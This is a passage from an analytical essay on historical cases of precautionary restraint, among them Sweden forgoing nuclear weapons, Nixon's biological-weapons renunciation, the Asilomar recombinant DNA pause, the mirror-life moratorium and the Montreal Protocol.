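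Money is an obvious rival explanation. The foreword to *Atomic Bombast* (Cole 1996) argues that Sweden could not afford a welfare state, strong conventional forces and a nuclear arsenal together. The army and navy expected most of the nuclear money to go to the air force, and the air force worried that bombs would leave too little money for its new fighter aircraft. At the end of the 1950s, the United States also made enriched uranium cheaper, on the condition that buyers promised not to use it for weapons. Sweden could then generate electricity more cheaply with light-water reactors, whose spent fuel is a poorer source of weapons material. American policy worked much as the third position recommends, by making restraint more advantageous.

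Others think Sweden gave up its own bomb because it could rely on America's. In 1960 the US National Security Council, the president's main forum for foreign and military policy, declared that the United States should be prepared to help Sweden if the Soviet bloc attacked only Sweden. Jonter found no evidence that the US government told the Swedish government this, but Swedish commanders seem to have concluded that the American "nuclear umbrella" covered their country. Cole, in *Sweden Without the Bomb*, describes a belief that NATO's nuclear weapons somehow protected Sweden. OSW, a Polish research institute, reports that Sweden secretly received American assurances in the 1960s. Bergenäs, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, mentions analysts who suspect there was a deal.

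The order of events slightly supports Erlander's case, since the doubts of 1957 came before the American declaration. But military cooperation with the United States was already deepening, and the belief in American protection made it easier for the armed forces and the Conservatives to give way. To the extent that Sweden relied on that protection, it exchanged one deterrent for another. A small country with a friendly nuclear power nearby can do this, but the whole world cannot, because some country has to keep the weapons that protect the others.

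Erlander and Undén also had a security argument that did not depend on American help. The Soviet Union had warned that no nuclear deterrent could be neutral, and Swedish leaders reasoned that a bomb would make their country a more likely target in a war between the blocs. If they were right, Sweden was better off without the bomb even if nobody else disarmed. Reasoning had changed the leaders' estimate of the payoffs, and they could act on it without an agreement with a rival.

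Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1968 as a state without nuclear weapons, and it has not built any since. Cole described the decision as "more of a moratorium than an eternal ban", because the country kept the ability to build them. Sweden joined NATO in 2024, and OSW reports that Sweden is open to protection from French and British nuclear weapons. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, helped organise a discussion of nuclear deterrence at the Swedish parliament in November 2026 (SIPRI, 2026).

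### The American renunciation of biological weapons

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969. The National Security Council's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 435th NSC Meeting* describes the policy in force since 1956, under which the United States would be prepared to use chemical and biological weapons to the extent that they made its forces more effective. By 1969 the country had stockpiled agents that could kill or incapacitate people or destroy crops.

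Defence secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review of policy on chemical and biological weapons in April 1969, and Kissinger (1969) ordered one on Nixon's behalf in *National Security Study Memorandum 59*. Officials from the State and Defense Departments, the arms control agency, the intelligence agencies and the White House science office worked on it for more than six months, with advice from outside scientists. A senior review group discussed a draft for ninety minutes on 30 October and sent it back for seven changes. According to minutes released by the Nixon Library (2019), these included a clearer distinction between offensive and defensive research and the arguments for and against ratifying the Geneva Protocol, a 1925 ban on using these weapons.

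A summary that staff of the National Security Council prepared for that meeting compares four policies on biological weapons:

| Policy | Staff assessment | Support among agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a full capability, including lethal agents | Unacceptable political cost and no military advantage to offset it | Possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Keep only incapacitating agents | High political cost; perhaps useful for striking first at a poorly equipped enemy | Possibly the Joint Chiefs |
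| Do research for both attack and defence | High political cost and doubtful offensive use | Possibly the Joint Chiefs |
| Do research for defence only | Enough to meet the threat | Every agency except the Joint Chiefs |

The staff accepted that a small amount of a biological agent could infect hundreds of square miles, but its effects were hard to predict or confine. The United States might not know whether or by whom it had been attacked until it was too late for a biological counterattack to achieve much. In an all-out nuclear war, biological weapons would probably add nothing. The staff concluded that lethal agents had "no clearly defined military utility".

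Nixon chose research for defence only. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), he said that biological weapons might cause global epidemics and affect the health of future generations. These public reasons partly matched the private ones, since both depended on how hard the weapons were to control. The Public Papers of the Presidents' *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969) calls the new limits "rational restraints".

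This decision does badly on the cost test, even though it looks like textbook deliberation, because most of the officials involved thought they were giving up something useless. After the same review, Nixon kept weapons they valued, including a chemical arsenal for retaliation. The United States had about 30,000 tons of chemical agents. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which formally set out the decisions, also exempts tear gas and herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam. A country with a large nuclear arsenal may even have gained from discouraging biological weapons, which were cheap and within reach of almost any industrial nation.

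A defender can answer that the officials knew the weapons were useless only because they had studied them. Nixon called the review the first thorough one of the subject at presidential level, and it did overturn the policy of 1956. Yet Laird may have reached a conclusion before the options were on paper. According to a staff meeting summary in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide to the declassified documents, Laird wanted in the summer of 1969 to stop using a single term for two separate programmes, "one for chemical warfare and one for biological research". The first item in Nixon's decision made this change. When the full council met in November, its members mostly discussed chemical weapons. The record therefore shows a careful comparison of options but little sign that anyone changed their mind.

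A scandal had also drawn attention to the subject. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near Dugway Proving Ground in Utah after the army tested a nerve agent from an aircraft. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), the main report from the review, lists testing and transport incidents among the causes of public controversy. Laird's request for the review mentioned concern about the government's "public posture". But Nixon kept chemical weapons even though one had killed the sheep, so Dugway helps explain why the government held a review in 1969 but explains much less about what the review concluded. This fits Kingdon's account, in which an event opens the window and earlier analysis supplies the policy.

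### The treaty and the secret programme

The staff had noted that only the policy of defensive research would let the United States support a British draft treaty against biological weapons. Negotiators completed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and it came into force in 1975. It bans developing, producing or stockpiling the weapons, but has no inspection system. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

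The Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

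Nixon promised that American intelligence agencies would watch other countries' programmes, although the National Security Council staff had warned that intelligence on biological weapons was "necessarily very limited". The Soviet Union also had difficulty judging what the United States was doing. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, later wrote that Soviet scientists had not believed Nixon's announcement. Nixon's order allowed research into offensive uses where defence required it, and such work could look much like a weapons programme from outside.

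If the weapons were useless, the United States lost little by giving them up alone, so its restraint hardly depended on what the Soviet Union did. Soviet leaders evidently thought the weapons were worth having, and nothing in the treaty made cheating unattractive. The United States could reach its own decision by reasoning, but a reliable agreement would have needed some way to check Soviet compliance.

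### The cases against the tests

None of the decisions passes all four tests clearly:

| Decision | Timing | Reasons | Cost | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain ends its slave trade, 1807 | Fails: the harm was long-standing, though no sudden crisis forced the decision | Passes | Passes on money, doubtful on politics | Passes, though the Atlantic trade lasted until 1867 |
| Britain frees its slaves, 1833 | Fails: a major revolt also came first | Passes for the public, less clear for ministers | Passes on money, doubtful on politics | Passes |
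| Sweden gives up nuclear weapons, 1968 | Passes | Passes | Uncertain | Passes so far |
| The United States renounces biological weapons, 1969 | Mostly passes, despite the scandal over chemical tests | Partly passes | Fails | Passes at home; the treaty failed to restrain the Soviet Union |

New documents could change these verdicts. The 1807 decision would fail the cost test if private papers showed that ministers expected the slave trade to become unprofitable anyway. It would do better on that test if letters from uncommitted members of Parliament showed that they voted for abolition against their own political advantage. For 1833, the most important papers would be ministers' discussions of Jamaica. If ministers thought Britain would lose the colony in another revolt, they were responding more to a crisis than to the petitions.

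A written American promise to Erlander from before 1957 would make protection the most likely explanation for Sweden's decision and the long debate much less important. Evidence that Swedish commanders thought they could afford the bomb, and did not count on American help, would weaken that explanation and make the debate more important. The archives may not settle the question, since a secret assurance might survive only in American files. Jonter (2001), in *Sweden and the Bomb*, did much of the documentary work for the Swedish nuclear inspectorate, which wanted to show that the country's weapons ambitions were over.

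The verdict on the American decision depends on what the armed forces thought they were losing. The staff summary mentions the Joint Chiefs mainly as possible dissenters and doesn't give their reasons. If a paper from them made a strong military case for biological weapons, it would show that Nixon gave up more than the civilians believed, and the decision would do better on the cost test. But if a note showed that Nixon and Laird had agreed on the outcome before the review began, the six months of analysis would only have justified a choice already made.

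## Scientists who paused their own research

In 1974 a group of American biologists asked their colleagues to stop experiments that no one had yet shown to be dangerous. Many of these biologists, including some of the group, wanted to do the experiments, whereas Nixon had given up a weapon that most of his officials thought useless. The group's request led to a conference at Asilomar, in California, which people still cite as a model for scientists worried about their own field.

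### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg joined DNA from a tumour virus to DNA from bacteria. The biologist Robert Pollack worried that such molecules might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that biologists grow in laboratories and that also lives in people's intestines. Berg could not be certain that his own staff were safe, so he agreed to pause the work. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, he also knew that many newcomers to the field were biochemists, who thought of viruses as chemicals and weren't used to microbiologists' precautions.

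By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where it worked. Alarmed colleagues wrote to the National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg for advice. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in the letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. Their concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and they accepted that the pause might end some worthwhile research. Cohen and Boyer both signed the letter. Everyone complied with the request, although many scientists protested.

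About 150 scientists met at Asilomar for four days in February 1975, with some lawyers and journalists, to decide whether to resume. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels, each adding to the one before:

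| Risk | Type of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Dangers are well understood and small | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking |
| Low | New organisms that should be no more harmful than existing ones | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth; staff access only |
| Moderate | A significant chance of causing disease or ecological disruption | Gloves; low air pressure, so that air flows inwards; bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
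| High | Disease or disruption could be severe | Air locks; showers on leaving; bacteria rigorously tested for their inability to spread |

They judged some experiments too dangerous for any existing laboratory, including those that used genes for toxins or DNA from highly dangerous germs.

The weakened bacteria in the table came partly from the meeting. Participants realised that they could engineer strains barely able to survive in nature, which might make the research safer by "many orders of magnitude". The discussion gave them an alternative to banning the experiments or accepting the danger.

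The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into detailed guidelines in July 1976. They required some experiments to use a strain of *E. coli* of which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Congress never made the rules law, but the NIH paid for most of the research and could withhold money from anyone who broke them.

The group that made these decisions was narrow, and nobody at Asilomar represented laboratory technicians or people who lived near the laboratories. The organisers also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Leaving these out probably made it easier to agree in four days, but it meant ignoring a serious danger, since the Soviet Union was then secretly expanding its biological weapons programme. Even on safety, Berg and colleagues acknowledged that molecular biologists did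 not generally study how bacteria survive in nature and would need help from people who did.

The feared accidents did not happen. Within a few years researchers had found that the dangers were minimal, and the NIH gradually relaxed its rules. Early precautions may explain some of the lack of accidents, but it continued after the rules were relaxed. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* quotes Berg as saying in 2007 that the scientists "overestimated the risks" but had no data and were sensible to be cautious. In 2015 he recalled that most of the committee had privately thought there was little or no risk, though nobody could say it was zero.

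The recombinant DNA case does well on the four tests. The scientists acted before any harm occurred, compared options and kept to what they had decided. The case is weakest on how much the scientists sacrificed. They gave up experiments that could have made their reputations, but in most cases for only about seven months, and by regulating themselves they may have avoided stricter rules from outside. Trial and error also helped them succeed. They could begin with weakened bacteria, watch what happened and loosen the rules as they learned.

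### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb could not start small in the same way. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a nuclear explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing more heat and spreading the reaction around the world. Hans Bethe calculated that the hot air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could replace it, so the reaction would die out. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up a fuller calculation in 1946, a year after the first test. They reached the same conclusion even with assumptions that favoured ignition, but thought the argument was complicated enough to deserve further work.

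The novelist Pearl S. Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, who led part of the bomb project, would have stopped if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. According to Buck, the calculated figure was slightly lower. Compton never disputed this account, but Bethe wrote in 1976 that ignition was "simply impossible" and that there had never been such a probability.

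If Compton accepted a risk of three in a million, that meant about 7,000 expected deaths in a world of 2.3 billion people, not counting future generations. AI Impacts thinks this may have been reasonable given what he believed was at stake. Yet Compton told Buck that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity, and Germany had surrendered two months before the test.

Very few people had any say. The project was secret, and the public learned of the question only many years later. Some officials in Washington knew because a document sent there mentioned the risk, and one scientist complained that every so often somebody would notice the mention and ask about it again. The physicists' reasoning was sound, but nobody outside the project could check it. They gave up nothing, so the episode is weak evidence about whether scientists would stop when stopping required a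 sacrifice.

Physicists published a later check of this kind, though only after press reports had alarmed the public. In 1999 some people feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, in New York state, might destroy the planet. A committee convened by the laboratory's director pointed out that cosmic rays constantly strike the Moon without destroying it. Another group of physicists put the risk from one type of dangerous particle below two in a hundred million, and called this limit safe. The physicist Adrian Kent objected that a risk of that size meant about 120 expected deaths over ten years, and that no one would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. He wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to help agree on acceptable risks well in advance.

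### Mirror life

Biologists are now trying to pause their own research on mirror life. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed units. A mirror organism would reverse both. Existing life could not evolve into one, because all its complex molecules would have to reverse together, but a laboratory might eventually build one.

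In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, warned in the journal *Science* that a mirror bacterium could cause a catastrophe. Their reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist being cut into the pieces that immune cells need to see, and don't reliably trigger antibodies.
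2. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many predators and natural antibiotics might not work on them either.
3. Mirror bacteria could still find food. *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form, so a mirror version could too.
4. They might therefore spread through many ecosystems and kill a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

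Engineers could make mirror bacteria depend on a nutrient found only in the laboratory, but that safeguard might fail, and somebody could remove it. Vaccines or new antibiotics might protect some people but could not protect whole ecosystems. The benefits of creating the bacteria would be small, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules, such as drugs that last longer in the body, without a living organism.

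Adamala and colleagues recommended a ban on research meant to create mirror bacteria, and steps to stop anyone from making a full set of mirror genes or proteins. They also suggested considering a system to monitor purchases of the chemical parts of mirror DNA. They wanted no new limits on ordinary work with mirror molecules.

The 38 authors included researchers who had long hoped to make mirror bacteria themselves, and most of the group at first doubted that the danger was serious. The US National Science Foundation had supported such work, awarding $4 million in 2019 to a team that wanted to design and build mirror cells, according to Ireland (2026) in *Danger in the mirror*. That year the foundation Open Philanthropy began funding research by the biologist Kevin Esvelt on biological risks, including mirror life, as Ornes recounts in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us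 all*.

Support for a ban grew quickly. In February 2025, attendees at a new Asilomar conference signed a statement opposing the creation of mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. Several American funders refused to pay for attempts to make it, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. WHO agreed in *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, whose leaders come from the United States, Europe, South Africa and China, is to recommend where governments should set limits.

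The main dispute is about research that stops short of creating a living organism. A mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machinery that makes proteins in cells, could make mirror drugs cheaper to produce but would also remove a major obstacle to mirror life. Some scientists want to prohibit building one. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Ireland that he would rather nobody built one, but could accept it if people never put it into a cell.

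Others doubt the danger itself. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist quoted in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, thinks mirror bacteria would compete poorly with natural ones and is unconvinced by a warning this early. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, but Ireland reports that the evidence on immune systems is less certain. Fady has called for experiments on this, which would not require making a mirror organism.

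GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a debate in Geneva, adds that much of the recent campaign is associated with philanthropies close to the existential risk community. That association is a reason to test the campaign's biological claims independently, though it doesn't make them wrong.

The limits on mirror-life research remain largely voluntary, but researchers appear to be keeping to them. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) found in July that no group was known to be trying to create a mirror organism. In February of that year, Ireland had seen no sign of a moratorium from the major scientific bodies. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), published by the research organisation RAND in November, estimates that the ability to create such an organism is perhaps ten to thirty years away.

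Mirror life passes the timing test more clearly than recombinant DNA did, and the scientists' change of mind is good evidence that reasoning influenced their decision. By their own account, what they have given up so far had few benefits. A ban on mirror ribosomes would be a harder test because it might mean giving up cheaper drugs. Nobody can yet make a mirror bacterium, so the effect of the restraint has not been tested against much temptation.

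### The unilateralist's curse

The temptation to build mirror life will grow if it becomes easier to make. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, John Glass, who co-wrote the *Science* warning, imagines a drug company that builds it and says "trust us, we'll keep this bio-contained". The company could cause harm without malice if it were mistaken about containment.

Suppose that ten groups could each make a mirror bacterium, and that doing so would be disastrous. Each group studies the evidence separately and has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that the project is safe. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65 per cent. With fifty groups, it would be over 99 per cent. In general, if each of *n* groups makes the mistake with probability *p*, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

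The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg used the term "unilateralist's curse" for situations in which the most optimistic group in effect decides for everyone. They proposed that groups share their evidence and reasoning, or defer to what the others would decide.

Deliberation can help by making each group less likely to err. If discussion reduced each group's chance of error from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the chance that any of the ten would proceed would fall from 65 to about 10 per cent. A binding majority vote would help far more, because six groups would have to make the same mistake. If errors were independent and each group still had a 10 per cent chance of error, the chance of this would be about one in 7,000. But real groups read the same papers and can overlook the same things, so a vote would be less reliable than that. If any one group could veto a project,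 a single mistake could block useful research.

The formula helps explain why the 1974 pause held. Few laboratories could do the experiments, the leading researchers had signed the letter, most of the work depended on one funder, and the pause was short.

Attempts to restrain people from sending messages to possible extraterrestrials have been less successful. Some scientists worry that these messages could attract a hostile civilisation. In 2007 a committee of the International Academy of Astronautics drafted a principle that an international body broadly representing humanity should decide whether to send them, but it was never adopted. Anyone with a powerful enough transmitter can still act alone, and AI Impacts reports that somebody sent a message as recently as 2017.

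A voluntary pause can delay dangerous work while few groups are able to proceed, but it becomes less reliable as their number grows. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board has warned that progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, allowing more people to try. Controls on mirror genes and their chemical components would limit that number. They would also hinder people who intend harm and whom evidence would not persuade to stop. *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that any system of rules must allow for some people breaking them. Society can limit the damage from such violations with most dangerous technologies, but a single violation involving mirror life might cause damage that it could not contain.

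## Whether disaster has to come first

Biologists paused research on recombinant DNA and mirror life before anyone was hurt. Acting early is harder for whole societies, because many people have to make sacrifices and much of the benefit may go to people who are not yet born. The hopeful reading of history depends on whether societies ever act before a disaster.

### Why governments wait

Shwom and Kopp (2019), in *Long-term risk governance*, searched economics, psychology, sociology and political science for the conditions under which societies deal with a long-term risk before a crisis. They found scattered theories and few tests of them, and the results were mixed. Their review is therefore more useful for identifying likely causes of early action than for judging how much each one matters.

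One likely cause is psychological distance. According to a summary of the review in Resilience's *Reform or ruin* (2025), a danger feels remote if it is far in the future, uncertain or vague, and people take precautions more readily when they are afraid. Group discussion and stories about future victims can make a danger feel more concrete.

Governments also discount the future, counting a later harm as smaller than the same harm today. At a rate of 5 per cent a year, $1 trillion of damage 100 years from now counts as about $7.6 billion today, and at 1 per cent as about $370 billion. Most institutions discount heavily, but in several surveys 30 to 50 per cent of people did not discount environmental harm at all. The respondents did not have to pay anything, so they may have overstated what they would give up. But discounting cannot explain why governments neglect a danger that could arrive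 next year.

Pandemics are a danger of that kind. In *How states deal with long-term destabilizing risks*, Heerma van Voss and Helsloot (2023) blame poor preparation on biased forecasts, political incentives that favour the short term, and badly designed international institutions. Using 2019 indices of pandemic preparedness, they conclude that almost every country had failed to take cheap measures with large benefits. The indices were imperfect, since one of the best known ranked the United States first and Britain second, and both went on to have high death rates from covid-19. But this suggests that even the countries with good scores were not ready.

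Shwom and Kopp think action usually needs a focusing event, such as a disaster. The event has more effect if experts and journalists already understand the problem and can explain what happened. Kingdon similarly thought solutions had to be ready before an opportunity to adopt them arose.

The effect may not last. Heerma van Voss, in *The Prevention Cycle*, found that governments greatly increased their efforts at counterterrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, flood protection after Hurricane Katrina and nuclear regulation after the Fukushima accident, then let those efforts decline as attention faded. American domestic spending on counterterrorism, for example, rose about fivefold to $74 billion in 2009 before falling. Some of these declines may have been sensible corrections of an overreaction. Heerma van Voss (2026), in *Thinking fast, governing slow*, also found that after a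 crisis states cut their core contributions to international organisations and gave more money for specific projects, which leaves the organisations less to spend on other dangers.

*Governments, beware*, a Radboud University article about this research, cites Dutch water policy as an exception because the Netherlands keeps flood prevention separate from day-to-day politics. Even so, engineers had warned that the dykes were too low, and the country began its major programme of sea defences only after a flood killed more than 1,800 people in 1953.

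A disaster can also use up the money and effort that prevention needs. *Focusing attention, defocusing policy* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026) models a government that must pay for rebuilding just as voters become more worried about the next disaster. If rebuilding costs enough, the government does less about the underlying risk than before. The paper illustrates this with the eight major storms that hit western Europe in 1990. Finland, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and Denmark had far more weather disasters than usual that year, and over the next decade they passed fewer laws to cut emissions than twelve of their neighbours did.

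This evidence is weak, as Galanis and colleagues accept. It covers only sixteen countries and counts laws without considering how strong they were. Denmark, for example, introduced a carbon tax in 1992, when few countries had one. But Galanis and colleagues also cite a study of 85 countries, which found that frequent or severe hazards were generally not associated with improvements in policy for reducing disaster risk. A disaster does not guarantee action, but whether societies can act without one is a separate question.

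### Four crises that stopped short of collapse

Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Crises Averted*, looked for societies that came close to breakdown and escaped the worst. They regard a society as heading for a crisis when ordinary people are getting poorer, too many ambitious people are competing for too few elite positions, and the state is running short of money. From an earlier sample of 168 historical crises, they chose four that ended mildly:

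| Society | Trouble that came first | Reforms | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Roman Republic, 494–287 BCE | Mass protests over debt, land and military service | Officials to represent the common people; an end to debt bondage; lawmaking power for their assemblies | Over a century without major popular unrest, then civil wars |
| Britain, from 1819 | The killing of protesters at Peterloo; riots and strikes | More people could vote; labour laws; changes to poor relief | No revolution |
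| Russia, 1855–1881 | Peasant unrest; defeat in the Crimean War | Abolition of serfdom; changes to the courts, schools and army | The tsar's assassination in 1881 and revolution in 1917 |
| United States, 1914–1939 | Bombings; fighting between miners and state forces | Labour protections; income tax; public works and pensions | Several decades of greater stability |

Hoyer and colleagues emphasize foresight among the powerful. In each case, enough of them accepted a loss of wealth or privilege to avoid something worse. Rome's ruling families needed the common people as soldiers in almost constant wars. Tsar Alexander II told the nobles of Moscow in 1856 that it would be better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait for it to abolish itself from below. After the fighting at the Colorado mines, John D. Rockefeller Jr., part owner of some of them, began to let workers elect representatives.

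These leaders were reasoning about a future danger, but violence had already begun in all four countries. Hoyer and colleagues chose these cases partly for that reason, since a crisis with no early signs would be almost impossible to find in the record. The cases therefore show that people can respond to a small disaster in time to prevent a large one, but they offer little evidence about dangers that give no warning.

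Reform was also easier for these states because all four had been expanding. Rome could give conquered land to its citizens, and millions of people left England, many of them for British colonies, where colonization did terrible harm to the people already living there. Hoyer and colleagues accept a pessimistic reading in which conquest and the fear of foreign enemies brought about much of the reform.

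Four cases chosen for their mild outcomes cannot show that reform caused those outcomes. Other societies may have made similar reforms and collapsed anyway, or these four may have been under less pressure from the start. Hoyer, Francois and colleagues (2026) describe averted crises as rare and say that most past crises ended in violence and the breakdown of institutions. The British case is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Parliament rejected the great petitions of the Chartists, who wanted the vote for all men, and the Poor Law of 1834 made relief harsher for many of the poor. Hoyer and colleagues call for a larger, systematically chosen sample before anyone draws general conclusions.

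### The ozone layer

People who think societies can act early often cite the treaty that stopped the thinning of the ozone layer. Unlike riots, the thinning was invisible without instruments.

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would destroy some of it. Manufacturers used these gases in spray cans, refrigerators and foam because they were stable and not poisonous. But their stability also meant that they did not break down near the ground, so they drifted upwards for years until ultraviolet light split off their chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a loose oxygen atom, and can then react with another ozone molecule, so one chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Molina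 and Rowland's work suggested an eventual loss of roughly 7 to 13 per cent of the ozone layer, but nobody had yet measured any loss.

Many Americans stopped buying spray cans that contained CFCs, and in 1978 the government banned most of them. Sweden, Norway and Canada took similar steps. CFCs were easy to replace in spray cans because manufacturers had cheap alternatives. After that, interest faded and the predicted danger shrank. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences expected an eventual ozone loss of about 16 per cent, but by 1984 its estimate was only 2 to 4 per cent. Meanwhile, industry was using more CFCs for refrigeration, foam and cleaning electronics.

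In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but required no cuts. They could not agree on limits, so they arranged further talks. Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about 40 per cent since the 1960s. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". Some scientists suspected chlorine, while others proposed changes in the winds or the sun's activity.

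Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had settled what was causing the Antarctic ozone hole. Industrialised countries agreed to freeze their use of CFCs at the 1986 level and then halve it by the end of the century. On the same day, an American research aircraft flew into the hole and recorded chlorine compounds rising sharply where ozone fell. Scientists announced the expedition's results about two weeks later. In March 1988 an international panel concluded that CFCs were the main cause of the hole, and that ozone had also declined over populated parts of the Northern Hemisphere.

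### What the treaty cost

The United States pressed hardest for large cuts, and it expected to gain from them. The Environmental Protection Agency compared the treaty with American cuts made alone (in 1985 dollars):

| | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Countries carry out the treaty | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |
| The United States cuts alone | $1,363 billion | $21 billion |

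Most of the benefit came from preventing deaths from skin cancer over many decades. The figures depend on uncertain forecasts and on the value the agency put on a life, but the treaty would have been worthwhile even if its benefits had been a hundred times smaller. The agency expected the United States to gain even from acting alone, so the leading country did not face a prisoner's dilemma.

Self-interest of this kind is partly a product of reasoning. Americans did not know they had an interest in getting rid of CFCs until two chemists worked out what the gases did to the ozone layer, and the people who stood to gain most were children or not yet born. The work on discounting suggests that governments often ignore such benefits. The American government probably took them into account because the cost was low.

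DuPont's interests are harder to assess. The company made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and had opposed regulation for years, but in 1986 it supported international limits. Critics argue that industry backed the treaty because it could make money from it. They point out that CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, and that a treaty would create a market for more profitable substitutes, which DuPont was well placed to develop. American manufacturers also feared that Congress would restrict them while their foreign competitors carried on.

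Profit can explain why DuPont was willing to accept limits on CFCs, but the timing of its decision to give them up seems to have depended on new evidence. As late as 4 March 1988, DuPont's chairman told senators that the evidence did not justify stopping production. Three weeks later, after the international panel reported, the company announced that it would phase out CFCs.

Negotiators also penalized countries that stayed out. Members would stop buying CFCs from countries that had not joined, and later stop buying certain products containing them. The treaty would take effect only when at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. As in Barrett's theory of trade penalties, these rules gave each country more reason to join once others had.

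### Later cuts and the state of the ozone layer

The 1987 treaty alone would have slowed the damage without ending it. In 1990 the members agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes. China and India, which had stayed out, joined soon afterwards. In 1992 the members moved the deadline for richer countries from 2000 to 1996, while poorer countries had until 2010. A 2016 amendment reduces hydrofluorocarbons, substitutes that do not harm ozone but do warm the planet. The World Meteorological Organization reports that 164 parties have ratified the amendment and expects it to prevent up to 0.5°C of warming by the end of the century.

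Monitoring helped members enforce the ban. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. After the Chinese authorities acted, emissions fell again.

Chlorine and similar substances above Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since declined by about a third relative to their level before the hole appeared, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

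The ozone hole still varies greatly from year to year. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest by area in 48 years of monitoring, though NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) adds that it was less deep than other large holes. An unusually strong ring of winds around the pole made it grow, and CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026) reports that it would have been larger still without the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that space debris and leaks of chemicals that factories use as raw materials could delay recovery by up to ten years.

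### How far it was foresight

Governments' promises grew as the evidence of damage did:

| Date | What scientists had found | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | A theory, with no clear loss of ozone | A few countries banned most CFC spray cans |
| March 1985 | The same theory, with a smaller predicted loss | The Vienna Convention, without cuts |
| September 1987 | A hole over Antarctica, with its cause in dispute | The Montreal Protocol, with cuts of half |
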